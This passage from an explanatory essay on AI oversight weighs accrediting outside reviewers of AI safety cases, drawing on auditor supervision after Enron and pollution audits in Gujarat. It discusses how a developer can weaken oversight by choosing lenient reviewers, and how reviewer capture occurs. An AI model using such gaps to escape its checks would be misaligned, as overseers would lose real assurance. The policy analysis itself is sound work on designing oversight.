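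### Whether accreditation would help

Accreditation reduces the damage a developer can do by choosing its own reviewer. In the earlier example, picking the most lenient of three reviewers left a 28 per cent chance of a flaw. If an accrediting body had excluded that reviewer, the most lenient one left would have been the one that misses half of all flaws, and the chance would have been 18 per cent.

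The body could identify the lenient reviewer by planting ten flaws in a practice case and requiring candidates to find at least three. A candidate who misses 90 per cent of flaws would pass about 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for one who misses half. Planted flaws are an imperfect measure of skill, but the test would keep out most of the weakest candidates.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Congress created the American body in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed following a large accounting fraud that its auditor had failed to stop. It can revoke an audit firm's registration, which gives firms a reason to lose a client rather than sign a false report.

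The case against accreditation is that a small group would decide who may join it. Current reviewers are the most qualified to write the test, and they would naturally test for the methods they use. Newcomers would have to learn those methods and pay for the process. If the methods had a blind spot, every accredited reviewer might share it. In the earlier example, an outsider who could catch half of the flaws in the blind spot was worth more than a fourth specialist, but that outsider might not pass the specialists' test.

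Some critics think the group is already too close to the developers. *Why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who works to prevent extinction from AI, argues that outside evaluation has ended up helping AI companies. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press for *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The developers' support for the California bills fits this view but also fits a sincere wish for stricter checks, so it isn't strong evidence for either.

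Accrediting reviewers for particular tasks would allow more people to qualify. Brundage and colleagues suggest different grades of certificate, with endorsements for specialities. A complexity theorist could then qualify to check the proof in a debate-based safety case without knowing how to run a cyberattack test, and an engineer from the nuclear industry could qualify to look for missing hazards. Each would need a few weeks of training in how AI developers work, but wouldn't need a career in AI evaluation.

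Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying reviewers is not enough to make their reports reliable. The state certified its pollution auditors, limited how many years in a row they could audit the same factory, and could withdraw certification from anyone who reported falsely. Auditors still reported that most of the factories breaking the limit for particulate matter were complying with it, until someone other than the factories chose and paid the auditors and rechecked their work.
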